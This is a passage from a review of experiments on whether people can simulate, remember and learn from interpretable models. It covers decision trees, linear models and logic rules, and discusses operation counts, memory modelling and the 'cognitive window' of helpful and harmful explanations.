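This simple account also predicts that 66% of people would get both answers right for trees and 45% for logistic regression, close to the actual 64% and 46%. Many of the errors may therefore have come from people who never understood the task, rather than from people who lost track in a long calculation. Slack and colleagues also suspected misunderstanding for the two arithmetic models. But the same pattern could arise if some inputs were easier than others.

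Slack and colleagues concluded that trees and logistic regression are interpretable in this sense and that neural networks are not. They counted a model as interpretable if people did better than guessing on both questions, which is a low bar. They give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check that a model calculated a client's risk score correctly, but a lawyer who got the right answer 64% of the time would be little use to the client.

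People also took much longer to run the neural networks than the other models, in some cases more than 30 minutes. With every model, they spent much less time on the changed input than on the original. Slack and colleagues took this as a sign that people were reasoning about the change instead of running the whole model again. For neural networks, where accuracy was close to 50%, people may have been guessing.

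### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues compared the three kinds of model on one scale by counting the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one input. They predicted that people would take longer and make more mistakes as this count rose.

In their example tree, as mentioned earlier, paths of 5 and 10 questions take 17 and 32 operations. At each question, the program fetches a value from memory, checks whether it has reached a leaf and makes a comparison. At the leaf, it fetches one more value and makes one more check. A path with d questions therefore takes

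3d + 2

operations. The museum tree, with two questions for every visitor, takes 8.

A person needs fewer steps, because they can see on a flow chart whether a box is a leaf. The difference hardly matters when comparing one tree with another, since the count still rises steadily with the number of questions, but it matters more when comparing trees with arithmetic models. Checking whether −80 is below a threshold counts as one operation, and so does multiplying −218 by 0.2, though most people would find the multiplication harder.

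As the number of operations rose, people took longer. Their accuracy clearly fell for trees but showed no clear trend for logistic regression or neural networks. Slack and colleagues suggested that the range of counts for these models may have been too narrow to show a trend, or that people who didn't understand the task had obscured it. Even for trees, the cause is a little uncertain. Long paths tend to occur in large trees, so people may have struggled with the size of the flow chart as well as the number of questions.

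### The suggested limit of 100 operations

People consistently failed with the largest neural networks. Slack and colleagues wrote that this could mean people struggle with models of more than 100 operations. The main problem, which they acknowledged, is that no tree or logistic regression in the study was that large, partly because it would have been hard to display. We can't tell whether people failed because the models had so many operations or because they were neural networks.

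Comparing models of the same kind also doesn't settle whether the number of operations was the cause. If it was, people should have done worse on larger networks, but accuracy showed no clear trend. The networks also differed from the other models in ways that have little to do with length. For example, participants had to carry results from one page to the next, and some may have been tired or bored after half an hour of arithmetic.

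It is also unclear whether the 100 operations cover one run of the model or two. When Slack and colleagues scored people on both questions together, they added the operation counts for the original and changed inputs. If the figure of 100 comes from that analysis, it corresponds to about 50 operations per run.

Taken literally, the limit would allow some enormous models. Following a path of 32 questions takes 98 operations, but a tree with 32 questions on every path has more than four billion leaves. Nobody could read the whole tree, though a computer could show a person one question at a time.

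A better test would use different kinds of models with the same number of operations. For instance, a logistic regression with 48 inputs would take 101 steps on a worksheet like the ones in the study. If people handled it well, neural networks would be hard because of their structure. If people failed about as often as with a neural network of the same length, the number of steps would be a more plausible cause.

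### Predicting apartment prices from two or eight features

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018; revised 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants used a linear model to estimate the prices of apartments in New York City. Unlike a yes/no answer, a price estimate shows how far off a person's calculation was.

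The simpler version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet therefore comes to $1,015,000. The other version kept these numbers and added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000, and they showed every participant all eight facts about each apartment. The groups differed only in whether the model used two features or eight, and in whether participants could see the coefficients.

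In the first experiment, 998 people used one of these four versions, and another 252 had no model. Those with a model first saw ten apartments with the model's prices and the real ones, then used a slider to guess the model's prices for new apartments. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York's unusually high prices had confused participants. The table shows the average distance between the guesses and the model's prices, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report in the 2021 version of their paper.

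| Version of the model | Average error, New York prices | Average error, lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible coefficients | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Two features, hidden coefficients | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| Eight features, hidden coefficients | $239,000 | $22,000 |
| Eight features, visible coefficients | $261,000 | $26,000 |

People predicted the two-feature model's outputs best when they could see its coefficients. With eight features, seeing the coefficients didn't help, and people who saw them did slightly worse than people who saw only the earlier examples. In the original version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported this difference as statistically significant in the first experiment, but warned that they had not planned the comparison and that the difference could be due to chance.

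According to calculations from the published New York apartment data, someone who applied the two-feature formula exactly would have been off by only about $27,000 on average, because of the rounding. Someone who ignored the model and answered $1.2 million every time would have been off by about $390,000. People who saw the two-feature formula did much better than that, but their average error was about five times what exact calculation would give. Many were probably estimating, even though the formula takes only two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction.

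Participants received $2.50 whether or not they did the arithmetic, so those with eight coefficients had even less reason to calculate. The experiment doesn't distinguish people who couldn't do the calculation from people who chose not to.

The eight-feature model may also have confused people for a reason other than its length. It gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to correct for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noted that people might have taken this for a mistake.

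The experiments are good evidence that people find it harder to predict a visible linear model with eight features than one with two. They don't show at what number of features between two and eight the difficulty begins, or whether it begins suddenly. A worksheet like the one Slack and colleagues used might have reduced the errors, since it would have prompted people to do each multiplication.

A small additional experiment suggests that people can learn a two-feature model well enough to apply it without being asked. Participants estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model's price. Those who had used the visible two-feature model on earlier apartments made estimates closer to the model's than the other groups did. The researchers suspected that these participants had learned the coefficients and begun to use them in their own estimates.

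### Visible coefficients and missed mistakes

After guessing what price the model would predict, participants saw its prediction and estimated what the apartment had actually sold for. On ordinary apartments, having a model helped. In the first experiment, people with a model were off by $232,000 to $248,000 on average, compared with $331,000 for people without one. They would have done better by copying the model, which was off by about $180,000. People with the visible two-feature model stayed no closer to its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model did to theirs, even though they were much better at guessing what their model would predict.

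Both versions of the model had an obvious weakness, because every bathroom added $350,000 however small the apartment. To see whether people would notice, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives a price of $1,516,000, and participants saw $1.5 million.

People who had seen the two-feature formula estimated the price of this apartment at $1.48 million on average. The other three groups with a model averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. Overall, people who could see the coefficients stayed significantly closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The second experiment gave the same result.

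The invented apartment had no real price to compare with, but the researchers also used a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. People who could see the model's coefficients estimated the apartment's price less accurately than those who couldn't, and people with no model were the most accurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected visible coefficients to help people catch such mistakes, but they found the opposite. They suggested that the extra numbers on the screen may have drawn attention away from the odd combination of rooms. People who had just accurately predicted the price the model would give may also have stuck too closely to it when making their own estimate.

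The third experiment, with 1,000 people, made both problems less likely. Participants estimated the prices of all the apartments before they learned anything about the model, and they never had to guess what it would predict. Seeing the model's coefficients no longer made them significantly worse at correcting its mistakes.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, tested the attention explanation more directly by warning half of the participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who couldn't. Nobody had guessed the model's price first this time, so sticking to an earlier guess can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

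These results are not evidence about working memory. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attributed the problem to information overload, by which they meant too much information on the screen rather than too much to hold in mind. They didn't measure what people paid attention to. Two visible coefficients were enough to cause the problem, so a smaller model probably wouldn't solve it, whereas the warning worked without any change to the model.

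Visible coefficients did help the researchers, who saw that the model overvalued bathrooms and used this to design apartments it would misprice. Participants saw the same formula, but they were estimating prices and had no particular reason to look for its weaknesses.

### A decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) asked people to predict a decision tree's moves in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The tree imitates a neural network that learned to play the game by trial and error. Part of the network condenses the screen into 16 numbers, and the tree chooses a move by comparing some of these numbers with thresholds.

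In the study, 50 participants worked out the tree's move in four situations from the game. The researchers recorded the participants' answers and how long they took. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the tree on a five-point scale.

The tree printed in the paper has at most three questions on any path, so it has at most 15 nodes. In the worked example, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is no more than 1.97 and feature 11 is no more than 20.08, which leads to move 7. By Slack and colleagues' count, this path takes 11 operations. It should be easy to follow, but because the features are only numbered, a reader can't tell why they lead to that move.

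Qian and colleagues chart the answers, times and trust ratings but give no overall accuracy figure in the text. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust. But the four questions listed in the appendix don't fit the printed tree. The questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, while the tree's first test is on feature 13, so nobody could get past it. Participants may have used a different tree, or the appendix may list the wrong values. Either way, readers can't check which answers were right or be sure how large a tree people were using.

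The study also used only one tree, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes with size. The full tree scored almost exactly as well in the game as the neural network it imitates, but Qian and colleagues cut the printed version to three levels to make it readable. Someone who followed the printed version perfectly would therefore not be simulating the tree that achieved that score.

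## Reading a rule compared with recalling it

Participants in Slack and colleagues' study could see the whole model while they ran it. Rawshan and colleagues instead showed people a decision tree or a set of linear weights on some trials and hid it on others, to measure how much worse people do when they have to remember the model.

Participants had to predict the output of a small neural network. One network classified wines as high or low quality, and another classified mushrooms as poisonous or edible, each using six features. The researchers relabelled the outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" to make prior knowledge less useful. The trees and weights were simpler models that imitated the networks.

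### How people used trees and weights

The researchers first asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud as they made predictions. With a tree in front of them, the students traced the path from the top. With the tree hidden, they tried to recall the first feature and its cut-off, chose a branch, and then tried to recall the next question. One student sometimes couldn't remember which feature came next. Another compared a value with 0.56 when the correct cut-off was 0.72.

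Some students applied the linear weights by doing the arithmetic, rounding as they went and ignoring small terms. This worked badly when the total was close to zero, the dividing line between the two answers. When the weights were hidden, one student felt sure of remembering them all, and another could remember only the first.

Other students skipped the multiplication. They looked at whether each value was high or low and remembered which way that feature pushed the answer. For example, a wine with a lot of alcohol and little vinegar taint was probably Type 2. Rawshan and colleagues call this strategy feature attribution. It doesn't require exact numbers, so people can still use it after forgetting the weights.

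### Accuracy with the model in view and from memory

The main study had 340 online participants. Another 300 people failed a short comprehension test and did not take part, so the results describe people who could already read the explanations.

Each participant worked with trees, weights or a mixture of the two. The simpler trees had at most two questions on a path, and the more complex ones had at most three. The simpler linear models had three nonzero weights, and the more complex ones had six. Participants made 40 predictions, some while they could see the explanation and some without it, and were shown the network's actual output after each one.

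For people who worked with trees, the results were:

| | Mushrooms | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| Following the tree perfectly | 90% | 90% |
| Tree in view | 78.7% | 74.8% |
| Tree hidden | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Someone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored only 90%, because the researchers chose cases so that each explanation matched the network 90% of the time. Some wrong predictions therefore came from people who had followed the tree correctly.

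As with Slack and colleagues' results, we can estimate how often people followed the tree by assuming that they otherwise guessed. By this estimate, they followed it on about 72% of mushroom trials and 62% of wine trials when they could see it, but only about 35% when it was hidden. The estimate is rough, because people could also make systematic mistakes or learn where the tree went wrong. Rawshan and colleagues did not report how often people's answers matched the tree's, which would have measured simulation more directly.

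People who worked with weights did not do significantly worse when the weights were hidden, and neither did people who worked with the mixture. On wine, people whose weights were hidden scored 72.3%, significantly better than the 63.9% scored by people whose tree was hidden. Rawshan and colleagues concluded that people can internalise weights more easily than rules.

The mushroom results support this conclusion less strongly. People who could see the weights scored 65.6%, well below the 78.7% of people who could see a tree. They may have lost little when the weights disappeared because the weights hadn't helped them much. Rawshan and colleagues suggested that trees did better on mushrooms partly because the relationships between the features and the output were less linear and partly because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

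The instructions may also have favoured the weights. The tutorial on weights suggested concentrating on the features that usually contributed most, and gave the example that high vinegar taint usually meant Type 1 unless alcohol or sulphates were also high. That rule is easy to remember and probably useful for the wine task. The tutorial on trees offered no such summary. It told people they did not need to copy the tree down because they would see it again, so some may not have tried to memorise it.

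### What people remember when the explanation is gone

Participants could also learn from the feedback without remembering the explanation. The main study had no group that received feedback but never saw an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the 63.9% came from remembering the tree.

A companion study by the same researchers, *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), suggests that learning from feedback matters. Twenty students thought aloud while predicting an AI's output from five features. Students who saw no explanation used the feedback to work out which features mattered, and ignored the others. Those who had seen explanations for earlier cases recalled what they could and inferred the rest. One remembered that a pH of 3.9 had counted strongly towards one answer, and reasoned that a middling pH would count less. These explanations scored the features of one case at a time, whereas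 the trees and weights in the main study applied to every case. In both studies, however, participants could draw on earlier cases.

Remembering roughly what each weight does may be enough to answer a yes/no question but not to estimate a number. In *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024), 160 people predicted an AI's estimates of house prices, which averaged about $590,000. One group learned a single linear model with four features and a fixed adjustment. This group was off by about $270,000 on average when the weights were hidden and $145,000 when they were visible.

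This difference overstates the effect of forgetting the weights, because the screen with the weights also showed the linear model's own estimate for the house, which people could start from instead of doing the arithmetic. Still, the result is a reason not to generalise from the wine and mushroom studies to every linear model. Someone who remembers only that bathrooms raise the price can guess whether a house is expensive, but can't say how many dollars each bathroom adds.

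### Changing the network's answer

Participants in the wine and mushroom study then did 40 counterfactual trials without feedback. In each, they had to change one feature by as little as possible so that the network would give the opposite answer.

On wine, people who had worked with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for people who had worked with trees. On mushrooms, the type of explanation made no significant difference. People did worse than on the forward task, but the percentages aren't directly comparable because people would get half of the forward questions right by guessing, while a random change to a random feature might succeed much less often.

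In the think-aloud study, people given trees usually changed the feature tested by the first or last question on the path. Changing the last answer usually works, because the neighbouring end point tends to have the opposite output. Changing the first answer sends the case into another part of the tree, where the output may be the same. Some people just repeated a change they had made earlier.

A person could also use the tree correctly and still fail, because success depended on the network's answer, not the tree's. Rawshan and colleagues simulated people who could see the tree and moved a wine's value across one of its cut-offs. These changes reversed the tree's output 61% of the time but the network's only 33%. The tree and the network agreed on 90% of the original cases, but a small change puts a case just past a cut-off, where the two are especially likely to disagree. Trees therefore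 scored low on wine partly because the tree was a poor guide to the network near the cut-offs.

Memory seemed to matter less for the counterfactual task. Rawshan and colleagues observed that memory limitations did not influence performance on it, but all participants had already done the 40 forward trials and so had seen the explanation many times.

### How one forgotten step breaks a path

To explain the results, Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of how a person uses trees and weights. Its memory comes from ACT-R, a widely used model of human cognition. Each fact about a tree is stored as a separate record, which ACT-R calls a chunk, although here it doesn't group anything together. Each question in the tree has one record for its feature, one for its cut-off, and one for each branch, showing where it leads. Each end point has a record of its output.

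With the tree hidden, the simulated person has to:

1. recall which feature the first question is about,
2. recall the cut-off,
3. compare it with the value on the screen and choose a branch,
4. recall where that branch leads,
5. repeat these steps until they reach an end point, then recall its output.

Whether the person can retrieve a record depends on its activation, which is

ln(sum of 1/√t over all past uses) − mismatches + random noise,

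where t is the time since each use. A record used once, 100 seconds ago, has a sum of 0.1. If the person used it only 25 seconds ago, or used it twice about 100 seconds ago, the sum is 0.2. Recent and frequent use therefore both make a record easier to retrieve. This gradual decline is known as the power law of forgetting. *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture* (2025) gives a general version with an adjustable rate of forgetting, which Rawshan and colleagues fixed in advance.

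The person retrieves the record with the highest activation if it is above a threshold, and otherwise retrieval fails. Questions near the bottom of a tree are the most vulnerable to this failure, because people use them least. In a full tree with three questions on each path, every case goes through the first question, but only one in four reaches each question at the bottom if cases divide evenly.

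People can also retrieve the wrong record, as the student who remembered the wrong cut-off did. When two questions use the same feature, the records of their cut-offs differ only in which question they belong to. That mismatch lowers the wrong record's activation by 1, but the wrong record can still be as active as the right one if the person has used it about three times as often. The noise can also cause the wrong record to be retrieved. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) explains that noise turns differences in activation into probabilities, so a stronger record is more likely to be retrieved but isn't always.

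As an illustration, suppose that each retrieval succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. A path with three questions needs three retrievals per question and one for the output, or ten in total. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A path with two questions needs seven retrievals, and the chance that all of them succeed rises to 48%. If people guess whenever a retrieval fails, and the tree matches the network 90% of the time, they would score about 64% with three questions and 69% with two. The 64% is close to what participants scored, but this is a coincidence and not an estimate of human memory, because participants also made mistakes with the tree in view and some of them had the smaller trees.

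Forgetting a weight usually does less damage. Each weight is one record, and someone who forgets it can still add up the others. Suppose three features contribute 6, −4 and 1, for a total of 3. Forgetting the weight behind the −4 or the 1 leaves the total positive and the answer right. Forgetting the weight behind the 6 changes the total to −3 and makes the answer wrong.

Feature attribution needs even less, because the simulated person keeps only a rough idea of each weight and adjusts it after feedback. In the wine simulations, this strategy scored 75.5% with the weights in view and 73.5% with them hidden.

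The computer model also chooses between strategies by weighing the chance of being right against the time required. It assumes one second to read an item and two seconds for each mental calculation. In the simulations of people who saw both kinds of explanation for wines, it favored following the tree, which took about 9 seconds, over feature attribution, which was slightly more accurate but took about 11.

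### How well the computer model fits

Rawshan and colleagues adjusted three settings of their computer model for each participant: how active a record must be before the person can retrieve it, how much the person minds spending time, and how noisy their decisions are. Across the 12 combinations of task, explanation and visibility, the simulated forward scores differed from the real ones by about 1.8 percentage points, with a correlation of 0.91. The model can therefore reproduce the pattern, but this is a weaker test than predicting new people's scores, because the researchers fitted the settings to the same participants' answers. The model matched counterfactual trials less closely, with a typical difference of about 5.5 points and a correlation of 0.72.

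The researchers also compared the full model with simpler ones. One assumed that people followed the tree but sometimes answered at random, and did not model memory separately. From the published fit scores, we can calculate the typical probability that each model gave to people's actual answers. A coin toss would give 50%. On wine, the full model gave 62% and the simpler model 51%. On mushrooms, the figures were 60% and 58%. After a standard penalty for extra settings, the simpler model scored better on mushrooms.

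People clearly did worse once the tree disappeared, but the mushroom answers give little reason to prefer this detailed account of how they forgot it.

### What the results mean for larger trees

People scored 11 to 15 points below what perfect use of the tree would have given them, even when they could see it and didn't have to remember its questions or cut-offs. Hiding the tree lowered their scores by another 11 to 15 points. Making a rule visible so removes a large source of error, but people still misread it, lose their place or decide not to follow it.

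People had to remember the hidden tree over many trials, which relies on long-term memory, so the drop from hiding it is also not evidence for a working-memory limit of four or seven items. The ACT-R equation has no maximum number of records. On this account, a bigger tree is harder to remember because people practise each part less and need more successful retrievals to finish a path.

This account implies that people should do worse from memory with three questions on a path than with two. However, Rawshan and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity, either overall or in combination with other conditions. Size may still matter, because the illustration above predicts a difference of only about five points, which a study requiring only 20 people per condition could easily have missed. The study also tested a very narrow range of sizes, since even the larger trees had at most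 15 nodes.

We can't safely use the computer model to estimate results for larger trees either. Its formula for how confidently a person follows a path adds up the distances between the case's values and the cut-offs. In the model, each extra question therefore strengthens the evidence or leaves it unchanged, even though it gives a real reader another chance to make a mistake. One value far from its cut-off can also keep the total high when another value is very close to its own.

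A direct test would have people apply trees with two, four, six and eight questions on each path, both with the tree in view and from memory. If accuracy fell steeply only when the trees were hidden, designers would need a much stricter size limit for rules that staff must memorise than for rules they can keep on the desk. It would also help to test people after a week, and to tell them in advance that they have to learn the tree. A nurse who has to know a rule by heart would presumably study it harder than someone who expects to see it again a minute later.

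## When a machine-learned rule helps or harms a person learning a game

Someone who can follow or remember a rule may not have gained anything from it, because they might have done just as well by studying examples. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie made this comparison a test of machine learning. He called a learning system weak if its predictions improve with more data, and strong if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong system also teaches what it has learned to people, who then do better than people who studied only the data.

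In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues reported the first experiment in which a program passed the ultra-strong test. They disguised the relation "grandparent" as a made-up chemistry problem and gave it to 43 cognitive science students who knew Prolog, a language for writing logical rules. A program called Metagol learned four rules for the relation from a few examples.

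Only one of the 22 students who tried to find the rules from the same examples succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.8 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.2 on a similar test. Practice can't explain most of the gain, because another 21 students saw the rules without first trying to find them and averaged 4.3.

These rules were hard to find but fairly easy to use. Similarly, people largely understood flowcharts of planning strategies that a program had discovered, and made better decisions with them, according to *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020).

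### The two conditions of the cognitive window

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Lun Ai, Stephen Muggleton and three colleagues considered whether a learned rule could also make people worse at a task. They measured the effect of an explanation as

E_ex = C_ex − C.

C_ex is people's average accuracy on new cases after they briefly study an explanation of the learned rules, and C is their average accuracy after they study only the examples. The explanation is beneficial if E_ex is positive and harmful if E_ex is negative. The formulas below also use H for the group of people, E for the set of examples, and M(E) for the rules that a learning program M derives from them.

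The researchers proposed that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window". The idea resembles Michie's earlier "human window", which *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) describes as based on the brain's limits on computation and storage.

The first condition concerns learning the rules. The researchers treated a learner as someone searching through possible sets of rules, and predicted harm when there are too many to search:

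E_ex < 0 if |S| > B(M(E), H), where B = m^n × p^((1+j)n).

Here |S| is the number of possible programs of the same kind as the learned one, and B is the largest number of programs that the group can search. A logic program consists of clauses, each of which gives a conclusion and its conditions. There are m templates for a clause and p predicates (named properties and relations) that can fill a template. A clause has at most j conditions, and n is the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can understand.

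The formula comes from counting choices. To write a clause, the learner picks one of m templates and fills at most 1 + j places, one for the conclusion and the rest for conditions. Each place can take any of the p predicates, so there are m × p^(1+j) possible clauses. The researchers used m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2 for their game, which gives 32 clauses. This allows 32² = 1,024 programs with two clauses and about a million with four.

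The second condition concerns using the rules. An explanation gives no benefit if applying it takes at least as much work as solving the problem without it:

E_ex ≤ 0 if Cog(M(E), x) ≥ CogP(E, M̄, φ, x).

Here x is any question people must answer after studying, and Cog is the cost of answering it with the learned rules. CogP is the cost of answering it with a "minimum primitive solution", a program that solves the problem using as few as possible of the basic predicates available in φ. The algorithm M̄ learns this program from the examples E.

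### Counting the cost of a winning move

We calculate Cog by listing every expression the program evaluates to reach an answer and adding up their points. A variable is worth 1 point, and so is "true" or "false". A constant is worth one point per character. A predicate is worth 1 point plus the points for everything inside its brackets.

The researchers' example is a game of noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe. X has the top left, top middle and centre squares, and O has the other three corners. The board costs 10, with one point for each of the nine squares and one for the predicate that holds them. Finding a legal move then costs 34:

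| Expression | What it means | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| move(board, S) | Which board can come next? | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| move(board, new board) | X takes the bottom middle square | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| true | The program has found an answer | 1 |

This move completes the middle column, so X wins. The learned rule for such positions, win_1, is "make a move after which you have won". By the same method, the effort of applying it here is 57 if the winning move is tried first, made up of 34 for the move, 12 for stating the question and 11 for checking that the new board is a win.

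Of those 57 points, 50 come from repeatedly writing out the board. People who can see the board don't have to do this, so the total is a poor measure of their effort. Like a count of operations, the total is more useful for comparing two ways of solving the same problem.

The researchers compared two learning programs. The older one, MIGO, can only make a legal move and recognise a win, and the researchers used its rules as the minimum primitive solution. The newer one, MIPlain, can also count pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

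For a win in one move, both programs learn the same rule, so it takes the same effort to apply and the explanation should not help. For a win in two moves, MIPlain's rule is to move so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none. The opponent can block only one pair, so you win with the other. MIGO can't count pairs, so its rule has to check that a win remains after every possible reply. MIPlain's rule therefore takes less effort to apply. Its rule for a win in three moves also takes less effort than MIGO's, but it has seven clauses.

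### The Island Game

The researchers first tried noughts and crosses itself with undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and people recruited online, and found that explanations had no consistent effect. They thought that the adults already knew the game too well to improve much and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. The nine squares became nine territories on three islands, each marked with one or more resources. A player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and wins match those of the original, but players are less likely to notice that they know the game.

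Participants chose the best move in 15 positions, of which five could be won in one move, five in two and five in three. They then trained on nine positions, choosing between two moves in each and learning which was right. One group also saw an explanation in words and pictures of why the right move worked and how the wrong one failed. Finally, everyone answered rotated and reflected versions of the original 15 questions, without explanations.

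Ninety people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The main analysis covered 58 of them whose first scores were close to the average, 29 in each group.

| Position | Clauses in the learned rule | Cheaper than the minimal solution? | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | 1 | No | No significant difference |
| Win in two moves | 2 | Yes | Better (p = 0.028) |
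| Win in three moves | 7 | Yes | Worse (p = 0.005) |

A standard correction for testing three kinds of position would require a p-value below about 0.017. The finding of harm meets this threshold, but the finding of benefit does not. It is also unclear what the test of harm compared, because the results describe a fall in the explained group's own score, while the definition of harm requires a comparison with people who had no explanation.

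The researchers repeated the experiment with students at the University of Bamberg, but analysed results from only seven who received explanations and two who did not. They found no significant effect, but a sample of nine is too small to support much of a conclusion.

### How the window differs from a fixed number of items

A fixed limit on a rule's size is the same for every reader. For example, an early program for learning chess endgames allowed roughly seven clauses in each definition, based on Miller's estimate of memory span. The three-move rule would fall well within that limit, since it defines each predicate in a single clause.

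The second condition of the cognitive window depends on what people would do without the rule. The one-move rule is the shortest of the three, but players gain little from it because they can just look for a line they can complete. The two-move rule could save a beginner from checking every reply, but an experienced player who already looks for double threats would gain nothing. This may be why explanations had an effect in the Island Game but not in noughts and crosses.

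The researchers compared the learned rules with MIGO's rules, not with what participants did. They had taught both groups what a pair was, and the game highlighted a player's own pairs in bold. People without explanations could therefore use a shortcut that MIGO lacked, so an explanation might have saved them less work than the formula assumes.

If the templates and predicates stay the same, the first condition amounts to a maximum number of clauses for a particular group of people, because |S| is greater than B exactly when the learned rule has more than n clauses.

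The number of clauses is also a doubtful measure of difficulty. Muggleton and colleagues report scores from Schmid and colleagues' experiment on family relations, from which we calculate averages of about 6.2 out of 7 for "great-grandparent", whose program had up to eight clauses, and 4.2 for "ancestor", whose program had only four. "Ancestor" may have been harder because its definition refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor). It also always came last, so tiredness may have lowered the scores too.

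### Whether the formulas predicted the results

The researchers estimated n from the same experiment they used to test the first condition. After the final questions, some participants described their strategies in writing. For wins in three moves, the online participants rarely mentioned more than one of the rule's requirements about pairs, and the students rarely more than two. The researchers inferred that the online group could manage two clauses and the students four. The seven-clause rule exceeded both limits, so they counted the harm as confirming the condition.

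This shows only that the formula can fit the results. Any value of n from two to six would have put the one-move and two-move rules within the limit and the three-move rule outside it. The three-move positions also required people to look furthest ahead, which could have been hard whatever the size of the search. People can also often follow a strategy they can't put into words.

A fairer test would first estimate each person's n using a different game. The researchers could then teach several rules above and below that person's limit and see whether harm began where the formula predicted.

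The second condition doesn't have this problem, because anyone can compare how much effort two programs require before running an experiment. But for one-move wins, it predicted only that explanations would not help. With 29 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, and there may have been little room for improvement on these easy questions.

The two conditions predict only when an explanation should do harm or bring no benefit, so the improvement on two-move wins is compatible with the formulas but doesn't follow from them.

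### Experiments since 2021

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested the second condition again with a sorting task. Participants used a balance scale to merge two rows of fruit, each already ordered by weight, into one ordered row. The learned rule for merging was the minimum primitive solution, so the researchers predicted that explaining it would not help. They found no significant effect on merging among the 79 people they analysed. They had also expected the explanations to improve performance on a later sorting task, but found no significant effect there either.

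People who learned to merge before they learned to sort were better at sorting than people taught in the reverse order. The researchers pointed out that a sorting program needs three clauses instead of five if it can reuse a merging rule, so knowing how to merge may have made the sorting rule easier to find. But the merge-first group had also practised sorting just before the final test, while the other group had learned merging in between.

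More recently, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations written by people and by language models. Participants learned to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that would rule out the most possibilities. They were then tested on circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 had only feedback on their answers, 62 also had explanations generated by language models, and 42 had short explanations written by experts.

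The planned tests found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three tasks. A later analysis of only the 56 people who had done well on their first question found that the expert explanations improved performance on circuits, while the longer generated ones made no difference. Language models had rated the generated explanations above the hand-written templates from earlier studies, so their ratings poorly predicted what would help people.

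The researchers suggested that the generated explanations were too complex for the task, which fits the cognitive window. But the window could also have explained the opposite result. If only the people who started badly had benefited, the second condition would account for it, since they had more work to save. When only the people who started well benefit, the first condition can account for it if we assume that the others could not learn the rule. The window could have ruled out either result only if the researchers had measured both limits beforehand.

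Saribatur and colleagues met a similar difficulty in their 2026 study of invented plants and mushrooms. Removing irrelevant details from the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, though people answered faster when the explanations also grouped similar habitats. One reason they suggested was that the full explanations were already simple enough. They plan to test this by varying how complex the full explanations are.

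None of these later experiments reproduced the harm that explanations seemed to do in the Island Game.

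## When people find larger models easier to understand

Machine-learning researchers often treat smaller models as more interpretable. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2019), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim questioned this assumption. They reviewed earlier studies, which had conflicting results, and found in their own experiments that people sometimes preferred the longer of two rules.

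### Experiments in which people used the models

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues tested business students who had never worked with decision tables, trees or rules. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. With larger models, they made more mistakes, took longer and felt less confident. They did best with decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case.

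Huysmans and colleagues proposed that a model stops being useful in practice above some level of complexity. But Fürnkranz and colleagues note that size mattered less in parts of that study, and that the students who took part may have known little about the subject of the models.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues varied the structure of decision trees and kept the format the same. Their 11 trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and insects, a familiar subject. The participants were data-mining experts, other computing specialists and students. Of the 69 who did the first task, 52 completed all 98 questions.

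| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 98% |
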